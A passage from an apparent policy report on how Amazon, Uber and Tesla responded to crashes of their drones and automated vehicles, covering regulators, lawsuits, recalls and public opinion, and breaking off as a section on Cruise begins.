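Later in 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. Nobody was hurt, but DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions* reported a fire and substantial damage. Amazon paused deliveries again, according to Aviation News' *Amazon Drone Deliveries Paused After Two Aircraft Crash Into Arizona Crane*. This time it resumed them two days after the crash, when the federal investigations had barely begun.

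In February 2026, another drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) recorded minor damage, a small grass fire and no injuries. On 20 November, a drone delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, a Detroit suburb, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. It lost a propeller, came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and got tangled in power lines, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* (2026). The FAA opened another investigation.

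These collisions show that the software changes of early 2025 had not solved every problem, though Amazon may have designed those changes for a different fault. They don't show that the drones were becoming more dangerous, because Amazon was expanding, and more flights would bring more crashes even if each flight were safer. There was also little sign of market rejection. In January 2026 the FAA authorised Amazon's Texas operations in its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026), and in May it authorised operations in Kansas City in a document with the same title.

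### Noise complaints and crash risk

People near Detroit were complaining about Amazon's drones months before the Huntington Woods crash. In June 2026, Hazel Park residents objected that the drones were too loud, flew too low and passed over too often (Osborne and Nagel, 2026, *‘Like a flying leaf blower’*). Leaders in nearby Auburn Hills asked residents for their views (Spencer, 2026, *Auburn Hills residents concerned over Amazon drone deliveries*). By August, the local debate also covered privacy and who controls the skies (The Spokesman-Review, 2026, *Drones bring packages, plus noise and privacy concerns in Michigan*).

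Even after the crash, IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026) reported renewed complaints about noise. This is understandable, because everyone under a busy route hears the drones every day, while very few people will ever have one crash on their property. Amazon could therefore satisfy many of its critics by reducing noise, without preventing any crashes.

Quieter propellers, for example, would not help a drone avoid a cable. Varying the routes would expose each household to less noise but put more households at risk. Flying higher might reduce noise and keep drones clear of cranes, but they would still have to descend to deliver packages, and the Huntington Woods drone hit the cable just after a delivery. Cutting the number of flights would reduce noise and crashes but would not make any flight safer.

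Residents who don't order from Amazon can't put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere. They can appeal to the FAA, which in June 2026 invited comments on its *Draft Environmental Assessment for Amazon Prime Air Package Delivery Operations in Omaha* (2026). However, an environmental review is better suited to objections about noise than to questions about how a drone detects cables.

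The FAA may soon rely less on case-by-case approval of drone flights. Under the main American rules for small commercial drones, most operators need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. A proposed rule, Part 108, would create a standard route to approval. It was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In some circumstances, the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. This would shift part of the duty to avoid collisions from drone operators to other pilots, who are also bystanders.

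## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018 to 2020

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a self-driving car. Over the next nine months, Uber changed its software, staffing and safety management. Customers had little influence on these changes, because the test cars had carried no passengers since November 2017. But Uber needed permission to use public roads, and it faced investigators, lawyers and a frightened public.

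### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 45 mph when Herzberg, pushing a bicycle, crossed the road ahead of it where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software responded.

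The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated unidentified objects as stationary. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

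| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then following the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and following the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then following the next lane |
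| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer avoid her and registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

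After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Hard braking can save a life even when it is too late to stop:

impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance

When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and a car braking at that rate needs about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph. If the brakes had reached that limit at once, the car would still have hit Herzberg, but at less than 20 mph. However, the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have helped much less.

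The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor management of risk, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there. Herzberg's blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement.

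### The safeguards Uber had removed

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Some employees warned managers that a lone operator would find it harder to stay alert.

Research shows that people are poor at monitoring machines that seldom fail, so an operator can become less attentive as the software improves. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

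Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Managers therefore knew about the problem before the crash. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

The Volvo also came with its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking automatically. Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, testing 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The simulated car missed her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but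 Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

Like the maker of the Therac-25, Uber had removed independent protections that its software could not fully replace. The risk might have been tolerable with either Volvo's automatic emergency braking or two alert people in the car, but Uber had removed both protections by the time its software failed to recognise a pedestrian.

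Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. Uber taught its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, but its software could not anticipate this in the same way. Industry guidelines published in 2015 already covered the training and supervision of test operators.

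Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars. California had adopted rules in 2014 that required a permit. In December 2016, Uber began testing in San Francisco without one, and the state revoked its cars' registrations. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, where it had already begun testing. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed the company with a statement mocking California for "more bureaucracy and more regulation". Uber later obtained a California permit and was testing in both states when Herzberg died.

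### What Uber changed before it resumed testing

Uber stopped all testing on public roads on 19 March, the day after the crash. On 26 March, Governor Ducey told Arizona's transport department to suspend Uber's permission to test there. Uber let its California permit expire at the end of the month, after the state said any renewal would have to address the Arizona investigation. It closed its Tempe operation in May and resumed testing on 20 December in Pittsburgh, where the unit had its headquarters.

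| | At the time of the crash | From 20 December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One operator | Two operators |
| Where and how fast | City routes at up to 45 mph | A one-mile loop at up to 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off in automated mode | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | One-second delay, then hard braking only if it could prevent a crash | No delay, and hard braking even if it could only soften the impact |
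| Predicting movement | Discarded an object's previous positions when its classification changed | Keeps previous positions and allows for people crossing away from crosswalks |
| Checking attention | Recordings rarely reviewed | A camera system sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | An independent safety department led by a specialist |

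Uber solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it worked with Volvo on rules for choosing between braking commands. It also let the brakes build force four times as quickly as before. Operators had to complete at least 30 hours of new training and could spend no more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat. Any employee could ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

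The NTSB asked Uber how its new software would have handled the crash. In Uber's simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross, began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided hitting her. This shows that Uber fixed the faults that killed her, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would have handled other unusual situations, because the engineers knew which crash it had to avoid.

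The lower speed was a more dependable improvement because it would make a crash less dangerous even if the software failed again. At 25 mph, a car has about 31% of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph and needs a proportionally shorter distance to brake.

Uber's safety practices clearly improved, but it is impossible to say how much its safety outcomes improved. The company was driving far fewer miles on an easier route, so it would probably have had fewer crashes even with the old software. Its earlier record had also given little warning of the crash that killed Herzberg. Before her death, Uber's cars had been involved in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

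### How afraid people became, and for how long

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In early 2017, 78% said yes (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). By December the figure had dropped to 63% (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). After the crash it rose to 73% (Insurance Journal, 2018, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*).

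That ten-point rise reversed two-thirds of the previous year's improvement. The Tempe crash may not explain all of it, since a driver using Tesla's driver assistance also died in a crash that March. AAA's next survey, in 2019, found that 71% were afraid, and the Cars.com article *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* linked this to recent accidents. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, suggested that the cause might be attention to such incidents or fear of the unknown (Insurance Journal, 2019).

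The later surveys are harder to connect to Tempe. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reported that 66% of respondents were afraid and that fear had not decreased since a spike in 2023. That spike came five years after Herzberg's death, so it probably had newer causes. InsideEVs reported that 61% of 888 people were afraid in 2025. The margin of error for that sample is about three percentage points, so fear was roughly back to its level just before the crash. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reported that only 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier.

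A separate series of surveys, reported in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), found that trust in highly automated cars and comfort with fully automated taxis fell over those years, while trust in driver assistance rose. The surveys covered licensed drivers who said they understood at least something about automation after watching a video about it. The foundation suggests that news of problems with robotaxis may have hurt the technology's reputation, but it did not test that explanation. Attitudes may have improved since then. In October, Broderick wrote in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) that Americans "may be warming up" to self-driving cars.

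These surveys measure backlash but not market rejection, because most people who told AAA they were afraid in 2018 had no self-driving taxi to boycott. AAA also asked about riding in the cars, whereas Herzberg was a pedestrian. Investors could have withdrawn their money, but they continued to back Uber's rivals. Insurance Journal noted that Honda and SoftBank's Vision Fund had invested a combined $5 billion in 2018 in Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit. Volkswagen was discussing an investment in Ford's Argo AI at a reported valuation of $4 billion.

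### What made Uber change

Uber had already stopped testing a week before Arizona's order, but the order prevented it from resuming there whenever it liked. Public anger may have influenced the order, though Governor Ducey could also have acted on new evidence alone. Tempe's police chief first suggested that the crash had been unavoidable. On 21 March, her department released video that showed the operator looking down just before the impact, and Ducey acted five days later.

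Pennsylvania had more influence on how Uber resumed testing. In July 2018, its transport department published guidance for testing automated vehicles, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Companies that wanted to test above 25 mph had to use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training. The permit was technically voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state, including Uber, obtained one. Uber limited its cars to 25 mph and still used two operators, which the guidance didn't require at that speed, so the rules can't explain all of its caution.

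Many of the specific changes came from two reviews of Uber's self-driving unit, one by Uber and one it commissioned from outsiders. The outside reviewers recommended senior managers for safety and training, and unannounced checks on operators. The NTSB largely credits their review for Uber's changes to its organisation. NTSB investigators also raised problems in meetings with Uber. The NTSB's final report came out in November 2019, 11 months after testing had resumed, so the agency could have influenced the restart only through those meetings.

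The reviews explain Uber's changes better than its reasons for making them. One possible reason is liability. On 28 March 2018, ten days after Herzberg's death, Uber reached a confidential settlement with her husband and daughter, which removed the risk of a public trial against them before Uber had fixed anything. A second death after such a well-publicised failure would probably have cost much more, so Uber had a financial reason to prevent one.

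Criminal law put less pressure on the company in the end. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but Uber could not have known that while it was planning its return. A grand jury indicted the operator supervising the car for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only person convicted, much as the experiments on partially automated cars would suggest. If companies can rely on operators being held responsible instead of them, they have less reason to design the operator's job well.

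Fear of losing customers probably mattered less than the need to regain officials' trust, because Uber could not develop its cars without access to public roads, which governments controlled. Uber's passengers could have switched to another ride-hailing app, but Polinsky and Shavell's pizza example suggests that few customers leave a company because it has harmed a stranger. Uber's managers may still have worried about the brand, and some may have been horrified by the death. The dates don't show how much each motive mattered.

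### Did rivals and regulators learn from the crash?

Several other companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, paused road tests after Herzberg's death. The pauses did not in themselves change safety practice, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he did not know that the company would do anything differently. A more lasting change came in Pennsylvania, where every company was testing with two operators by November 2019. The state's guidance explains that change at least as well as concern about public opinion does.

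Arizona punished Uber but kept its rules, which did not prohibit the practices that led to the crash. By the time of the NTSB's report, another company could still test there with one operator and without submitting an application, as Uber had. In October 2018, Ducey set up a research institute to advance automated vehicles and help develop policy, but this imposed no requirements on companies.

The federal government also relied on companies to volunteer safety information. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, invited developers to report on their approach to safety, but it did not require or evaluate these reports. Only 16 companies had submitted one by late 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California. Some reports were much more detailed than others.

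The NTSB cannot make anyone follow its advice. In letters sent on 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days to these recommendations:

- **NHTSA** should make the safety reports mandatory and check whether each company's safeguards are adequate, including how it monitors its operators' attention.
- **Arizona** should require an application that explains how a company will manage crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts assess it before issuing a permit.
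- **The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators**, which represents state officials, should tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same process.
- **Uber** should finish building its safety management system, a formal process for finding risks and checking that precautions against them work.

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. This gave regulators better data on harm, but it did not meet the NTSB's request for a review of each company's safeguards. Such a review, unlike a crash report, could have revealed before Herzberg's death that Uber was using only one operator per car, rarely checking operators for phone use, and disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

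Uber told investigators in May 2019 that its safety management system would take four to five years to complete. In December 2020, with more than two years left on that timetable, it sold its self-driving unit to Aurora Innovation, another developer of automated vehicles. The sale came 33 months after the crash, so it is weak evidence that market rejection drove Uber out of the business. The high cost of developing self-driving cars could explain the sale just as well.

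## Tesla's driver assistance: deaths, recalls and a jury verdict, 2016 to 2026

Uber's test cars had no paying passengers when one of them killed Elaine Herzberg. Tesla, by contrast, sells its driver assistance to the public, and it kept selling it through a decade of fatal crashes. Buyers did little to make the company change, and some wanted fewer safeguards. Tesla added most of the stricter safeguards after regulators intervened.

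### How Autopilot crashes happen

Tesla introduced Autopilot in October 2015. It combines cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road the whole time. Tesla advised drivers to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads such as freeways, but they could turn it on almost anywhere with adequate lane markings.

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was using Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a tractor-trailer turned across his path. Investigators estimated that he had seven to ten seconds to see the truck, but neither he nor the car braked, and he died when the car went under the trailer. Another fatal crash happened in July 2023, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a highway in Warrenton, Virginia.

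NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the agency's review of 956 reported Autopilot crashes. NHTSA excluded about half because there was too little data, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes | How the design contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The car drove into something ahead | 211 | It did not keep drivers attentive enough to react |
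| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | Drivers could use it in conditions Tesla advised against |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | Cruise control kept the car moving |

For 109 of the crashes in the first group, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The answer was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds. The distance it needs to stop is

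stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At about 70 mph, a car's stopping distance is about 117 metres, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. An attentive driver could therefore have stopped even for a stationary truck. In the crashes where NHTSA could tell how drivers responded, 82% had not braked or had braked less than a second before impact.

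NHTSA's main complaint was that these drivers had passed Tesla's own attention checks. The agency compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak checks with a system that drivers could use freely. Autosteer also switched off when a driver adjusted the steering, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed.

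### Counting the deaths

By October 2025, news reports, lawsuits and official investigations had linked 65 deaths worldwide to Autopilot or to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced Tesla system that also handles city streets but still needs a supervising driver. NHTSA investigations or expert testimony had verified 54 of them. NHTSA's review counted just 14 deaths because it covered only American crashes up to August 2023 in which a driver's misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part.

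Even the larger count could be too high or too low. American manufacturers must report a fatal crash if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact, even if the system did not cause it. But Tesla learns of crashes mainly through the car's mobile connection, and a violent crash can destroy the antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data had missed.

The electric-car news site Electrek (2026) found that Tesla redacted every crash description in its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. Tesla also withheld the software version, so the public cannot tell Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes.

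In August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, who was driving in the other direction. Police said the driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a federal filing in which Tesla had marked the system "Verified Engaged". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

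According to Electrek, Tesla told regulators that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public. Tesla may have been worried about competitors rather than customers, but buyers can't react to a crash if they never learn that the car was steering itself.

### What Tesla's safety statistics compare

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that a company has "a moral obligation to deploy" automation that reduces deaths, even if people sue and blame it, because those it saves never know they were saved (Fortune, 2022). For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, compared with about one per 702,000 miles for American drivers generally.

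That ninefold gap does not mean Autopilot makes driving nine times safer. People use it mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose every car, with or without Autopilot, has 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on other roads. If 95% of Autopilot miles are on freeways, its rate is

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.575 crashes per million miles

If only 30% of other drivers' miles are on freeways, their crash rate is 1.55, and Autopilot would look 2.7 times safer even if it prevented no crashes. *Nhtsa adas self driving crash data tesla*, on techyes.pages.dev, raised this objection, noting that Tesla's reports left out where most of the driving took place.

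The cars in Tesla's comparison differ, as well as the roads. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicles, pointed out in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* that Tesla was comparing new cars full of safety equipment with old ones that lacked it. He also criticised the company for leaving out injuries and deaths.

Tesla mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes police record. Comparing its count directly with police-recorded crashes would greatly favour Tesla. Tesla has fixed this part of the problem for FSD by basing its national average on a federal sample of more serious crashes. Its count still omits crashes that its cars fail to transmit, a gap that Senator Markey's office criticised in June 2026.

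The government's early figures caused similar confusion. NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, and reported that crash rates had fallen by 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. The agency later clarified that it had not assessed whether Autosteer worked or checked whether drivers were using it.

### Sales and share price after the crashes

Many of those who died in Autopilot crashes were Tesla's own customers, yet its deliveries rose almost 24-fold between 2016 and 2023.

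| Year | Cars delivered | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 76,000 | Brown's death |
| 2018 | 245,000 | Walter Huang's death in Mountain View, California |
| 2019 | 368,000 | Naibel Benavides Leon's death in Florida |
| 2021 | 936,000 | NHTSA opens its larger investigation |
| 2023 | 1.81 million | Autopilot recall |
| 2024 | 1.79 million | Musk campaigns for Donald Trump |
| 2025 | 1.64 million | Musk works in the Trump administration; Benavides verdict |

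Sales might have grown faster without the crashes. Tesla was opening factories and launching cheaper models, which could have hidden the loss of some nervous buyers. But any loss was too small to interrupt its growth.

Tesla's share price shows no clear penalty either. The shares fell by about 8% on 27 March 2018, when the NTSB began investigating Huang's crash, but investors were also worried about the company's debts and slow production of the Model 3. The shares rose by about 1% the day after Tesla filed the 2023 recall. They fell by about 2% on the day of the Benavides verdict, but the S&P 500 fell by 1.6% that day, which could account for most of the drop.

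Buyers may have blamed the drivers, as people did in the experiment on partially automated cars. That would fit the AAA Foundation's finding that trust in driver assistance was growing.

The sales declines of 2024 and 2025 are poor evidence of a delayed reaction to the crashes. Musk's political role led to protests at Tesla showrooms, and some owners publicly gave up their cars. Tesla also had ageing models and stronger Chinese competitors, and the US tax credit for electric cars ended in September 2025. These causes are hard to separate, but the protesters were objecting to Musk's politics, so better driver monitoring would not have satisfied them.

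### What prompted each change

The NTSB identified the main problems early. After investigating Brown's death, it recommended in 2017 that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and find a better way to detect whether drivers were paying attention. In February 2020, after also investigating Huang's death, the board classified Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

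Tesla and the National Transportation Safety Board had a poor relationship. The board removed Tesla from the Huang investigation in 2018 after a dispute over releasing information. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* reported that Musk had abruptly ended a call with Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman. Sumwalt later praised Uber's chief executive because he "did not hang up on me".

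| Change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| New timing for hands-off warnings on some roads | After Brown's death | The crash and federal investigations |
| Cabin camera starts checking attention in some cars | 2021 | NTSB criticism and publicity about drivers fooling the steering-wheel check |
| Stricter monitoring and one-week suspensions | December 2023 | Two months of meetings with NHTSA |
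| "Supervised" added to the name Full Self-Driving | 2024 | California's case over the names |
| "Autopilot" dropped from marketing in California | Early 2026 | A threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence |

Bad publicity may have contributed to the first two changes, since nobody had ordered them. The link between NHTSA's investigation and the 2023 recall is much clearer. The agency began presenting its findings to Tesla on 16 October, and Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December.

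NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the recall's software changes. Tesla made some warnings larger and monitored drivers more closely just after they turned Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. A new setting switched off cruise control along with Autosteer, which addressed the accidental shut-offs. Because Tesla could send the software over the air, it had updated 98.8% of the cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

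The recall updated the cars, but fixing the problem was harder. In April 2024, on the day it closed its investigation, NHTSA opened *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), a review of whether the changes had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, across all three groups. With the cabin camera covered, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began. The new cruise-control setting was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. Autopilot still worked on roads with cross traffic, like the ones in Williston and Warrenton.

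The crash counts could support a more favourable view of the recall. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA attributed 216 crashes to the three groups, or about 18 a month. The count for the four months or so after the recall was 20, or about five a month. However, the second count was preliminary, some crash reports arrive late, and many cars did not get the update immediately. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion.

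Some customers, by contrast, wanted fewer safeguards. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, describes a Twitter user who suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience should stop getting reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, and NHTSA looked into it. Experienced users may be the most tempted to stop watching the road. For them, the pressure to increase adoption favored a more convenient product, even if it was less safe.

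Regulators also had more effect than customers on the names Tesla used. NHTSA said "Autopilot" invited drivers to trust the system too much, whereas rivals used words such as "assist". In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding against the company and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and in February 2026 the department dropped the suspension. California is Tesla's largest American market, so even a short suspension would have been expensive.

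### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. His Model S went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed one bystander, Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured another, her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a bystander's death in a crash involving a Model S on Autopilot, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元*. The jury found the driver, McGee, mostly at fault, but still ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

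Tesla appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. That limit would cut the total damages from about $243 million to $172 million.

The full sum is only about 0.25% of Tesla's 2024 revenue of $97.7 billion. The verdict will matter more if other juries follow it, because Tesla would then have to expect to pay damages after each similar crash. Makers of medical devices seem to have improved their products during years of mass litigation, but one verdict under appeal puts much less pressure on a company. The verdict also came after the recall, so it cannot explain the changes Tesla made in it, though earlier lawsuits may have contributed.

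Regulators have therefore changed Tesla's behavior more than courts or customers have, but only slowly and partly. More than six years passed between the NTSB's recommendations and the recall, and even then Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

### Full Self-Driving and robotaxis in 2026

By early 2026, Tesla had stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and was promoting FSD instead. AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (2026) counted 1,043 reported driver-assistance crashes involving Teslas in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026. More people were using FSD, so the crash rate per mile may have fallen, but Tesla publishes no independently audited mileage that would show whether it did.

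NHTSA has several inquiries into the newer system.

| Subject | Opened | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in glare, fog or dust | October 2024 | Advanced analysis of 3.2 million cars since March 2026 |
| Running red lights and other traffic violations | October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation, with more information requested in December 2025 |
| Gaps in Tesla's crash reporting | August 2025 | Still open in March 2026 |
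| A Texas crash into a house that killed a resident | June 2026 | Investigation opened; the driver said driver assistance was on |

The visibility inquiry is the furthest along, having reached the stage that NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency was examining nine incidents, one of them fatal, and found that FSD often gave no warning of poor visibility until just before impact. Tesla updated the software, but CBT News reported that the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents. The traffic inquiry began with 58 incidents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025).

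Tesla can fix simpler faults quickly while regulators are investigating. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an inquiry into a feature that lets drivers move a parked car remotely, after Tesla improved the feature's detection of obstacles and blocked cameras. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) notes that none of the reported incidents involved a major crash.

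Tesla began running robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Particle's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxi Pilot Hits 14 Crashes as Reports Show Redactions* reports 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by January 2026, or one per 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) reported that this was four to eight times the rate for human drivers, depending on the comparison. The rate was this high even though most of the cars had carried safety monitors, who could intervene, until Tesla began removing some of them in January, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026).

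With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the measured one. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap, but differences in which crashes people report might explain some of it. In May 2026, Tesla released descriptions of all 17 robotaxi crashes it had reported by then. For the previous year, it had been the only operator to withhold them entirely. Electrek found a few of the crashes worrying but concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them, so withholding the descriptions had made Tesla's record look worse than the details justified.

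On 3 September 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. They have no steering wheel or pedals, so if one hits someone, there will be no inattentive driver to share the blame with Tesla. NHTSA opened an audit the day they entered service into how Tesla had certified that they met federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). In October it also began considering a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in school zones.

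## Cruise: a permit lost and a company closed, 2023 to 2024

Cruise was carrying passengers without a driver years before Tesla, and a single accident eventually took its whole fleet off the road. General Motors (GM) had bought control of the San Francisco company in 2016. In October 2023 a Cruise car ran over an injured pedestrian and dragged her along the street. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and GM abandoned the business in December 2024. A regulator stopped the cars, with little influence from customers, partly because of what the car did and partly because Cruise had not explained it.

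### Blocked fire engines and a 3–1 vote

San Francisco officials objected to robotaxis well before the crash. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* lists some of the fire department's complaints. Robotaxis twice blocked firehouse driveways, so another station had to send an ambulance to a medical emergency. One stopped on a one-way street and forced a fire engine to find another route to a burning building. Another parked with a tyre on a fire hose.

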